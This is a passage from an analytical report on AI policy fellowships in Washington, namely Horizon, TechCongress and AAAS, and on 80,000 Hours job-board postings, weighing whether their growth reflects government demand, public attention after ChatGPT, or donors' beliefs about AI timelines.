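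A burst of interest within Congress would explain this well, but so would the programme having a year's record to show sceptical offices, or more people in the second cohort wanting to work in Congress. Heinrich's office also took its first fellow before ChatGPT came out. The fellow, a physicist from the chipmaker NVIDIA, arrived in 2022 to work on technology and energy and to support the Senate AI Caucus.

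### Fellows and money

The table separates the fellowship from Horizon's other work, such as talks, workshops and one-to-one career coaching. That work had reached a few hundred people by November 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, but few of them can have been fellows. Dashes mark missing figures, not years without activity.

| Year | Applications closed | Fellows | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
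| 2021 | First cohort, 15 September | None yet | – |
| 2022 | Second cohort, 18 September | 15 started: 10 in think tanks, 3 in the executive branch, 2 in Congress | $2,869,940 grant for the first cohort, plus $222,005 by Horizon |
| 2023 | – | More than a dozen AI fellows at work in October | $4,214,849 |
| 2024 | 2025 cohort, 30 August | – | $5,243,974 |
| 2025 | 2026 cohort, 28 August | More than 85 fellows and alumni in total | – |
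| 2026 | 2027 cohort, 30 August | – | – |

The first cohort was less of a move into government than its size suggests. Five of the fifteen fellows worked on biosecurity. Of the ten who worked on AI, seven went to think tanks and three went into government, two in Congress and one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The think tank placements are weaker evidence of government demand, because think tanks are not part of government and some of them depended on the same donor. CSET, which took one of the first fellows, received another $42 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, by Politico's count.

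Cohorts have grown since, but not by much. If the 85 people in Horizon's 2025 figure were all fellows from the first four cohorts, the three later cohorts averaged about 23 each, against 15 in the first. Political interest in AI grew far more over the same years. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowship programmes were too small to meet the needs of candidates or hiring managers, and if he was right, the number of fellows understates demand.

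Published figures for the cost of the first year differ. Good Ventures puts it at $2.87 million. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces data from tax filings, shows that Horizon spent $222,005 in 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

All three figures can be right, because they cover different things. The $2.87 million paid for the first cohort, at about $191,000 per fellow including some running costs. It went to the fellows and some of their hosts without passing through Horizon's accounts. The $222,005 is what Horizon spent in 2022, when it was setting up and screening the second cohort. Its two employees earned $33,750 each, which looks like a few months' pay. If Horizon started work in the autumn of 2022, its first year ended in the autumn of 2023. It had spent $4.44 million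 by the end of December 2023, and most of the second cohort's salaries fell in the second half of that year, so $2.66 million is about what one would expect it to have spent by the autumn.

Horizon's 2022 filing suggests that its launch money from Good Ventures came earlier than 2023, the year listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of its funders. The profile gives the size of the grant as $11,837,990. To show how widely it draws support, a charity has to report how much its large donors gave beyond 2 per cent of its total support. For Horizon, 2 per cent was $238,760 and the excess was $11,599,230, which together exactly equal the Good Ventures grant.

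Good Ventures therefore supplied all but $100,000 of Horizon's income in 2022, and Horizon still had nearly all of that income in the bank at the end of the year. The filing does not include the month of the donation, but ChatGPT could have prompted it only if Good Ventures had agreed to and paid almost $12 million within 31 days of ChatGPT's release. Zwetsloot also says the plan was always to launch a separate organisation.

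Horizon has since found other donors. It took in $4.35 million in 2023 and $13.09 million in 2024, which reduced the Good Ventures grant to about 40 per cent of its income to date. Much of the rest came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other people's gifts, so the original donors are hard to identify. At the end of 2024 Horizon held $19.9 million, nearly four times what it had spent that year, so a lack of money evidently did not keep the cohorts small.

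Horizon also funds its apparent competitors. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants of $544,000 to FAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These grants complicate any comparison with programmes whose funders have no view on timelines, since growth in an older programme may now be partly due to Horizon's money.

### What the programme looked for in applicants

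The selection criteria changed between 2021 and 2023, and the change later became part of a public argument. In 2021, Open Philanthropy listed three things it would look for besides the right level of seniority, in this order: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", aptitude for policy work, and some expertise in technology. Answering questions that August, it said it was particularly excited about fellows who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, and that this was one way it differed from TechCongress and AAAS.

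The call for the second cohort dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with the funder's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Politico found a separate Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview.

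By October 2023 Horizon's own page about the fellowship had no such language, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the 2026 call, in which Horizon seeks people who want to work on the hardest problems in emerging technology policy. The call's description of whom Horizon wants does not mention sharing a donor's priorities.

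Zwetsloot's statement may well have been true of Horizon's practice when he made it. But the fellows then working in Senate offices had come through the first two rounds, whose criteria both included alignment with the funder. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. Even if the consultants made every choice themselves, they could still have been applying criteria that Open Philanthropy had published under its own name.

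The criteria don't show how strictly they were applied. Three of the first fifteen biographies mention work at groups concerned with existential risk or the long-term future, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another fellow had organised for Data for Black Lives, a civil rights group, and one had worked on algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in civic technology. The group was fairly mixed, though the biographies are weak evidence of what the fellows believed about AI.

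None of the wordings refers to when advanced AI might arrive, so an applicant who expected it in 2080 could have fully shared the funder's priorities. The early criteria are good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk motivated the programme, but hardly any evidence that revised forecasts did.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

In October 2023, a month after the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. At least two fellows had attended the forum, which was closed to journalists and the public. Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight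 from OpenAI.

Critics' two main complaints were about conflicts of interest and transparency about funding. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder had specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows' money came from.

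The other complaint was about priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to one built by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt and spoke of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

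Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, that its fellows held diverse views on existential risk, and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money then came from Open Philanthropy. The tax filings suggest that most of it did, since the Good Ventures grant made up 73 per cent of everything Horizon received in 2022 and 2023.

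Levine said the payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Politico said many experts disputed this. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to philanthropy.

The host offices said they were in charge of their fellows' work. A spokesperson for Heinrich said senior staff always supervised the fellow, and one for the House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The offices have an obvious reason to say this, but they could also have ended the arrangement if a fellow had pushed someone else's agenda too openly.

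The story spread quickly. In the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) presented the fellowship as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside".

The same criticism came from the political right in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to fellows who had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists support. One had been at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

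Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and that hosts decided what fellows did. The Examiner also reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. It counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A programme pushing offices toward one party's view of AI would probably have had more lopsided placements, though both parties include supporters of export controls.

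### Whether offices asked or accepted

The argument about ethics rests on a disagreement about who started these placements. Critics say a funder planted people, which would mean the supply of fellows came first and government demand was incidental. If Horizon instead filled a need, offices already wanted the help.

The programme's procedure supports a position between the two sides. A think tank recruiter, rather than the offices, had the idea for the fellowship, a philanthropic funder paid for it, and the programme selected its fellows before any particular office had agreed to take them. Yet all fifteen members of the first cohort found hosts in 2022, when few people outside the field were talking about advanced AI. Zwetsloot said that the first round had shown "a real demand among the policy organizations", and he repeated a comparison of Horizon to a dating app for people with mutual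 interests who can't find each other. Politico reported that supporters and critics alike saw the network as largely a product of Washington's lack of technical staff.

The strength of demand is harder to judge because hosts got the fellows for free. What happens after the outside funding ends is more informative. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors written after Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. This retention shows that the fellows wanted to stay, but not whether their hosts hired them.

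Some hosts offered their fellows jobs that the government itself would pay for. The Senate Commerce Committee had given its AI fellow a full-time job by October 2023. That fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, so the committee didn't need the fellow for help with ChatGPT. The two fellows in the Examiner's account of export controls also received such offers to stay in government.

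These programs do not seem to have led to many posts devoted to AI, at least in the House of Representatives. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, reported in October 2026 that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to become the first, by recruiting an AI fellow to his own staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran told Irwin that in every other office, the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects.

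## Fellowships run by others

It is hard to tell from Horizon alone why the number of AI fellows in Washington grew, because its main donor had its own reasons for wanting them there. Other programmes placed scientists and engineers in the same offices, but their founders were not acting on beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive. If these programmes moved into AI when Horizon did, government demand or public attention is the simpler explanation, whereas the beliefs of Horizon's donor matter more if only Horizon grew.

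### TechCongress before ChatGPT

The nonprofit TechCongress, whose fellows usually spend a year in a congressional office, is the most useful comparison. Its founder, Travis Moore, once had to settle Representative Henry Waxman's position on a complicated cybersecurity bill while working for him. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Moore found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions and had to ask a big technology company instead. He started TechCongress in late 2015 with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The Ford and Knight foundations were helping to pay for the second class, according to TechCongress' *Announcing our 2017 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016).

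The table combines early class sizes from WorkScoop's *TechCongress welcomes new innovation fellows to Capitol Hill* with TechCongress's own announcements. The last column counts fellows whose announced portfolio mentions AI, and dashes mark years without a count.

| Year | Fellows | Fellows with AI in their portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | – |
| 2017 | 4 | – |
| 2018 | 7 | – |
| 2019 | 8 | – |
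| 2020 | At least 12 | – |
| 2021 | 16 | – |
| 2022 | 19 | 1 |
| 2023 | 19 | 10 |
| 2024 | 13 | 6 |
| 2025 | 14 | 8 |
| 2026 | 15 | 9 |

From 2022 onward, the figures are the number of people named in each announcement. TechCongress has given slightly higher totals for 2022 (20) and 2024 (16).

TechCongress grew almost tenfold before ChatGPT was released and has not grown since. Much of the growth followed grants from the Knight Foundation. The foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018) announced $1 million to expand the programme from six fellows to 16 a year by 2020. The announcement came a few months after senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, in hearings that many people took as proof of how little Congress understood technology. The pandemic also prompted growth. TechCongress' *Announcing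 the 2020 Congressional Innovation Scholars and Digital Service Fellows* (2020) said the nonprofit had tripled its early-career class to six as the country went into lockdown.

Knight gave another $2.5 million in June 2022 so that TechCongress could expand from 16 to 24 fellows a year. If TechCongress had reached 24 in 2023, as planned, the increase would have looked like a response to ChatGPT, even though the money came five months before ChatGPT's release.

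Congress had by then begun to copy the idea. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore described a fellowship that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen had written into a defence law. Congress and the Department of Defense ran it jointly, modelled it on TechCongress and expected its first full class that autumn. Congress showed more demand by setting up its own programme than its offices had by accepting free fellows. But the demand was for technologists of all kinds, and it existed before most politicians were paying attention to AI.

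### How AI entered the fellows' work

In January 2022, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* listed ten fellows, who worked on subjects such as data privacy, cybersecurity and Medicaid data. None had AI in their portfolio. The list for the June class included one fellow working on AI, in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Of the ten portfolios TechCongress announced for the January 2023 class, six included AI.

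TechCongress' choice of recruits can't explain this jump, because it recruited generalists for that class before ChatGPT came out. Applications were due by 10 August 2022, more than three months before the release. *Applications are open for our 2023 January Fellowships* (2022), TechCongress' call for that class, gave blockchain, algorithmic accountability and privacy as examples of the issues Congress needed help with. Moore also told Bordelon that it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. More than half of the recruits ended up with some AI work after ChatGPT's release.

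Four offices took fellows in both January 2022 and January 2023, which allows a rough comparison. Senator Bill Cassidy's fellow worked on health data in 2022, and the next fellow's topics included AI, cybersecurity and customs. The Senate Homeland Security Committee also added AI. Senator Ron Wyden's new fellow covered algorithmic accountability, which is close to AI, and the portfolio in Senator Mark Warner's office hardly changed.

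A change of vocabulary explains very little of the increase. Staff who wrote "algorithmic" in 2022 might have written "AI" a year later, but counting both terms raises the 2022 figure only from one to two and the 2023 figure from ten to eleven.

It is harder to know whether offices or fellows wanted the AI work, because fellows interview with several offices and choose among them. For the evaluation *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. In seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow, the deciding factor was the office's committee assignments. If offices still decided this way in 2023, they took technologists because their committees had technology business, and that business determined what the fellows worked on. But the fellows had also read about ChatGPT and may have asked for AI work.

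Only three of the 80 TechCongress fellows in the classes from 2022 to 2026 had AI as the only subject in their announced portfolio. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) reports that one of them joined Senator John Thune, and TechCongress placed the other two in the House in January 2024. The rest combined AI with privacy, telecommunications, antitrust or export controls. In 2026, the AI work that TechCongress listed included data centres and their energy supply, the future of work, and national security. None of the portfolios mentions catastrophic risk. Congress evidently wanted people who could handle AI, but the portfolios are weak evidence that it wanted people from AI safety.

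### The AAAS rapid response cohort

AAAS had been placing scientists in government for 50 years, and in 2023 it had more than 270 fellows across Congress and the federal agencies. It seldom ran fellowships on a single issue, but that October it added a "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows, all in the Senate. According to Bordelon, they went to Heinrich, Cassidy, Wyden, Mike Rounds, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. Five had PhDs, and two had worked for big technology companies.

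The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie asked the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, whether the next class would include anyone working on AI. He pointed out that Congress was already interested in AI legislation, but AAAS's normal cycle would bring no specialists until September 2024. The deadline that worried him was set by Congress's calendar, and he told Bordelon nothing about when AI might become transformative.

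AAAS went from idea to launch in about two months, so its decision dates from July 2023 or soon after. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Senate's plans for AI legislation were all public by then, and any of them could have prompted the decision. A new programme on Horizon's timetable would have taken more than a year to go from decision to placement, but an established organisation with spare money and willing hosts can respond to events within a few months.

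Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Mundie was one of the individuals; he gave a small sum and had written to friends at the companies to ask for contributions. These were Google's and OpenAI's first grants to AAAS. None of the five companies paid for the society's wider fellowship programme that year, so they were evidently interested in AI staff for Congress rather than scientists in government generally.

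This drew the same complaint as Horizon's funding had two months earlier. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said technology companies had a long record of using their money to gain an unfair advantage. AAAS replied that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they wanted to help Congress understand the technology.

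The companies' involvement suggests a motive that neither explanation of the policy turn includes. Companies that expect regulation have reason to want the people drafting it to understand their industry, and perhaps to sympathise with it. The number of fellowships can therefore grow when a legislature becomes active, even if no office has asked for help and no donor has changed their forecasts.

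AAAS later chose another cohort of the same size as the one in 2023. Wood (2025) reports that it selected six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates for congressional placements running from September 2025 to August 2026. With about 38 candidates for every place, a lack of applicants can't have kept the cohort small.

### Programmes inside the government

The executive branch acted later and on a larger scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme for experienced technologists. GSA (2019) announced 20 new fellows in October 2019, and at least one of their projects already involved AI. The first class devoted entirely to AI came in June 2024. MeriTalk's *GSA Sets First AI-Focused Cohort of Technology Fellows* reports that it had 11 fellows in eight agencies.

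Two months later, GSA welcomed 70 early-career technologists to its US Digital Corps (GSA, 2024). More than 2,000 people had applied, a record, and over 40 of the 70 were to work on AI-related projects.

Both classes stemmed from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It named the Presidential Innovation Fellows as a way to bring AI talent into government, and the Digital Corps class was part of the hiring drive that followed. Because the government was recruiting for itself, these classes are stronger evidence of demand than fellowships funded by philanthropists. But the projects included widening access to justice and improving the electricity grid. The agencies wanted people who could use AI, and a researcher worried about losing control of it would not have been an obvious candidate.

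The same order led TechCongress to set aside its rule against single-subject fellowships. In 2024, it advertised a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, later renamed the AI Security Fellowship, to place people in departments such as Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. It planned to take "several" people with at least seven years' experience, starting in August or September, on a stipend of $190,000 a year. TechCongress described the scheme as a stopgap that would show agencies the value of hiring such experts themselves. Its 2020 fellows had similarly piloted a digital service for Congress, which the House made permanent in January 2022.

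Universities and think tanks added smaller schemes. Stanford set one up in 2023 that, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, gives graduate students ten-week summer jobs in government. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, teaches people who already work in Congress. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes a six-week course, which ran for the second time in 2026. R Street seems unlikely to have been persuaded that advanced AI will arrive soon, and its interest suggests that by then groups of many political persuasions wanted to influence what congressional staff thought about AI.

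### Reading the comparison

Horizon's programme clearly came first. Open Philanthropy committed to AI fellows by August 2021, and three of them were working on AI in government in the summer of 2022, when TechCongress had one such fellow out of 19. A general rise in demand for AI specialists can't easily explain that early start, because TechCongress was best placed to notice such a rise and showed little sign of it. Open Philanthropy's priorities explain it better, although they concerned catastrophic risk in general and did not depend on a new forecast.

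The growth in 2023 doesn't need that explanation. Within about ten months, AI spread through TechCongress's portfolios, AAAS broke with its usual practice, and Horizon's fellows reached more Senate offices. Several offices took fellows from more than one programme. Heinrich took fellows from Horizon and TechCongress in 2022 and from AAAS in 2023. Rounds had fellows from Horizon and AAAS in 2023, and TechCongress sent him one to work on AI and science policy in 2025. These senators don't seem to have cared much who paid for the fellows, as one would expect if they simply wanted the expertise. Because some offices took several fellows, the number of fellows overstates how many offices were interested.

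The comparison can't separate government demand from public attention. Senators, donors, fellows and programme directors all encountered ChatGPT at the same time, and TechCongress's portfolios included AI before Congress had done much about it.

The programmes are not fully independent of one another either. Horizon's grant to AAAS helped launch the AI cohort. OpenAI, another donor, exists to build AGI, so it almost certainly has a view on timelines. Horizon also gave a larger grant to FAS, which makes the AI safety fellowship there a poor comparison too.

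TechCongress is a cleaner case because its AI work grew inside a programme whose main donors were funding something broader. Horizon's $240,000 would have paid little more than one AI Safety Fellow's stipend for a year, and TechCongress says it takes no corporate money and gets no more than a fifth of its budget from any one funder. Its larger grants were not for AI. Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* records $615,000 in November 2023 for general support and for strengthening the organisation, and Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000, in 2023 and 2026, under democracy and governance.

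Cohort sizes are a poor guide to demand even at TechCongress. Its yearly total fell in 2024, while interest in AI was high, because it had decided to try one larger class a year instead of two smaller ones. TechCongress says the decision came out of a staff retreat in April 2023 and was partly a response to the growth of AI. For 2026 it hoped to place 20 fellows but announced 15.

A lack of money also limits how many fellows can stay after their fellowships end. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third are able to. An aide to Wyden said that offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and would need fellows less if they had bigger budgets.

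## What the job postings count

Job postings should be a better guide to demand than the number of fellows a donor can afford, because an employer who advertises a job usually intends to pay someone to do it. For AI safety and governance, the public figures come largely from the 80,000 Hours job board. However, its staff choose every job listed, and their criteria have changed several times since 2021.

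### How staff choose the jobs

Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and hear about other openings from experts, colleagues and outsiders. They then ask whether each role could help someone work on one of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or build the skills and contacts to do so later. This normally takes less than a minute for a familiar employer. They take longer over unfamiliar employers and sometimes consult outside experts.

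Most vacancies fail this test. In one year shortly before 2020, staff reviewed about 20,000 vacancies and posted about 1,000. A slightly looser standard that accepted 6 per cent of the same vacancies instead of 5 per cent would have added 200 postings, increasing the board's size by a fifth without any employer creating a job.

Staff also label each job. The board's public spreadsheet has columns for the main problem area, other problem areas, required degree and type of role, plus tags for experience and skills. A job can have several skill tags. The tags depend on judgement too, and on which tags are available. Until mid-2024 staff filed strategy jobs under operations, so only two AI postings from before June 2024 have the strategy tag, while 298 later ones do.

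80,000 Hours says the board probably underrepresents several kinds of job, including jobs outside the United States and Britain, jobs at new organisations, and jobs at organisations so large that staff can't review every vacancy. Because federal departments are very large, the board may miss many American government jobs. Employers also tell 80,000 Hours that they are keen to hire people with decades of experience, but they often don't advertise such posts publicly.

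A posting also doesn't show that anybody changed jobs. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found opportunities through its job board in 2024, when the board published 5,498 vacancies. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, but even then the board would have filled fewer than one in ten of those vacancies.

### The growth in AI vacancies

The yearly totals below come from the review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025. The monthly averages for AI come from its early 2025 newsletter article, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, and dashes mark years without an AI count.

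| Year | All vacancies | AI-related, per month | AI-related, per year | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 3,212 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 4,317 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 63 | 756 | 14.5% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 105 | 1,260 | 22.9% |

The total tripled in four years, but it is nearly useless as evidence about the policy turn. It includes jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It grew fastest in 2021, by 76 per cent, and slowest in 2024, by under 6 per cent. 80,000 Hours was also putting more work into the board. In early 2022 it advertised for someone to run the board, and its *Open position* promised to "considerably increase" investment in the hope of reaching millions of users a year. The new head would manage a curator who worked with an outsourced team to collect vacancies.

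Monthly AI postings rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. To calculate AI's share of all vacancies, we multiply each year's monthly average of AI postings by twelve and divide by that year's total vacancies. The share was about 14.5 per cent in 2023 (756 of 5,210) and about 23 per cent in 2024 (1,260 of 5,498).

AI postings therefore increased by 504 while the total increased by only 288. Postings on everything else must have fallen by 216.

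Growth seems to have slowed after the January record. The board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. If that count and the monthly averages use the same definition of an AI job, subtracting the postings from March 2023 to December 2024 leaves about 115 to 125 a month since the start of 2025. That is 10 to 20 per cent above the 2024 average, whereas the rise from 2023 to 2024 was 67 per cent.

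### How much of the rise could be selection

Judging by the counts alone, the entire shift toward AI could come from a change in how 80,000 Hours staff divided their time. Spending less time on global health and more on AI would have produced the same pattern, in which AI postings rose, all others fell and the total stayed nearly flat. 80,000 Hours says that it has become better at adding jobs over the years and that this may have affected the trends.

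In one case, a count rose because staff changed which jobs they looked for. Jessica Wen (2024), of the careers group High Impact Engineers, kept the 80,000 Hours job board's email alerts for jobs in physical engineering, such as mechanical and biological engineering. The alerts went from fewer than five a month before July 2023 to around ten a month afterwards. A sudden increase in useful engineering jobs seemed unlikely to Wen, because many of the employers had existed for years. 80,000 Hours then told Wen that its staff had made a push that June and July to find technical jobs in biosecurity. All the engineering alerts from those two months were for technical biosecurity jobs.

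That push added about five postings a month. AI postings rose by 42 a month between 2023 and 2024, so explaining the whole rise would take about eight such pushes. That seems like a lot for a small team to make without mentioning any of them, though AI was also the problem the team cared about most.

The 80,000 Hours job board's selection worked in the other direction for OpenAI. In 2024 the board's manager said that its staff had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now posted only the company's information security and direct safety jobs. 80,000 Hours later told newsletter readers that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the past year, a decline probably caused in part by its own restriction.

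Requests to the headhunting service offer a rough check, because hiring managers make them and the board's staff don't choose them. The service covers AI safety and governance and some related biosecurity work. Requests rose 25 per cent, from 104 in 2023 to 130 in 2024. If AI vacancies had grown at that rate, the board would have posted about 945 in 2024 instead of 1,260, and the AI share would have been about 17 per cent. On this assumption, roughly 300 of the 504 additional postings came from something other than growth in vacancies.

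That estimate is very loose. Employers ask for help with only some of their vacancies, and they may have asked more often in 2024 simply because the service, which restarted in 2023, had become better known. Still, the estimate suggests that the rise from 14.5 to 23 per cent exaggerates the growth in demand.

Selection matters more because expectations about AI timelines can influence it. After adopting its focus on AGI in 2025, 80,000 Hours reoriented the board toward jobs that could help AGI go well and spent somewhat less time on other areas. In July 2026 it went further, announcing in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would no longer post mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The first reason the board's manager gave was that transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years. The manager had been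 less confident of this before the models released since Claude Opus 4.5.

Here a forecast update directly changed what the board contained, so the AI share will rise after July 2026 even if employers advertise exactly the same jobs as before. We can't assume the same thing happened in 2023, because 80,000 Hours has given no such account of the board for that year. But postings are supposed to measure demand, and if beliefs about timelines can also change the count, it is a poor way to tell the two explanations apart.

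### Where the policy jobs were

Of the 3,654 AI postings, 890 (24.4 per cent) had the policy tag, compared with 43 per cent for research, 20.7 per cent for software engineering and 18.7 per cent for information security. A posting could have more than one tag. Nearly half of the policy jobs were also tagged as research, so a person who moved from research into policy would often have kept doing some kind of research.

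Policy skills were more prominent in leadership roles, such as director or head of team. Of 349 such roles, 33.8 per cent had the policy tag and 8.6 per cent had the research tag. This may reflect the kind of leader employers hire through advertisements, since they fill many senior posts privately.

Nonprofits posted the most AI jobs in 2023 and 2024, but companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024. 80,000 Hours cautions that nonprofit jobs may be overrepresented because it works closely with other nonprofits and finds their vacancies easily. Given this bias, the governments' brief lead is more impressive, assuming its staff did not suddenly start searching government websites more thoroughly.

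Public institutions account for 386 of the 3,654 postings, and 215 of those, or 56 per cent, came from the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023. The other 171 were spread over three years and several countries. They included jobs at Britain's competition regulator and the European Commission, as well as a few in Singapore and Australia.

American government jobs therefore made up at most 171 of the postings, or fewer than five a month, and the real number must be lower. The early peak in government hiring may have been largely British, so the rise in government postings is poor evidence that the American government wanted AI experts.

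The small number is also weak evidence that American demand was low. The board may miss much federal hiring, and a congressional office that takes a fellow it doesn't have to pay has no vacancy to advertise. 80,000 Hours noticed more people searching the board for jobs in Washington in February 2025, when the Trump administration was looking for federal jobs to cut, but this meant more candidates, probably just as vacancies were disappearing.

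The institute's postings also complicate the idea that government demand drew people out of technical work. Of its 215 postings, 54 per cent had the research tag, 39 per cent the policy tag and 33 per cent the software engineering tag. Of the other public institutions' postings, about 75 per cent had the policy tag and 12 per cent the software engineering tag. An alignment researcher could have joined the British government and continued doing technical research.

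Judging by the employers' names, most of the policy jobs were outside public institutions. Public institutions had 212 of the 890, nonprofits 131, the largest AI companies 90 and universities 51. The remaining 406 were at organisations too small or obscure to sort with confidence. Growth in policy postings could therefore reflect donors funding think tanks as easily as governments hiring.

### A rise that began before the new ranking

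In its newsletter article, 80,000 Hours reported that jobs needing policy skills became more common in the second half of 2023 and stayed common through 2024, "coinciding with our updated career path rankings". But 80,000 Hours did not move governance into first place until August 2024, about a year after the increase began, so the new ranking coincided only with the later period, when these jobs were already common.

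The ranking can't have caused the initial rise, then, either by encouraging employers or by giving the board's staff a reason to look for policy jobs. More plausibly, the rise influenced the ranking. One reason 80,000 Hours gave for the new ranking was that many more governance roles had become available, and its own board was an obvious place to look for evidence.

If it did look there, the reasoning was partly circular. Suppose the board's staff had decided in spring 2023, because of GPT-4, that policy was becoming more important. They would have searched harder for policy jobs and found more of them, and a year later their colleagues could have cited the rising count as a reason to rank governance higher. I know of no evidence that this happened with policy, but it did happen with biosecurity engineering in the same summer.

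Mid-2023 is a better date than August 2024 for a change in what employers wanted. Employers need time to approve a job and write the advertisement, so they probably made many of the decisions behind the rise in the first half of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and around that of GPT-4.

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could do policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what governments or companies should do. They said demand was high because opportunities to put useful policies into effect had started to come up more often, and few people could both judge whether a policy would do good overall and work out how to implement it.

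That is close to the demand explanation, and Clarke's summary of the hiring needs doesn't mention shorter timelines. But none of these employers was a government office. They were responding to governments' apparent readiness to act, which is weaker evidence of demand than a government wanting to hire. Clarke also warned that organisations interested in hiring somebody did not necessarily have a vacancy.

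### Substitutes for the missing years

We can't use the 80,000 Hours job board to compare AI hiring before and after ChatGPT, which would be the most helpful comparison. The set of 3,654 postings begins on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, and 80,000 Hours has published no separate count of AI postings for 2021 or 2022. In the summary of its review of those years, 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that clicks on vacancies had tripled since 2020, but that figure covers every subject.

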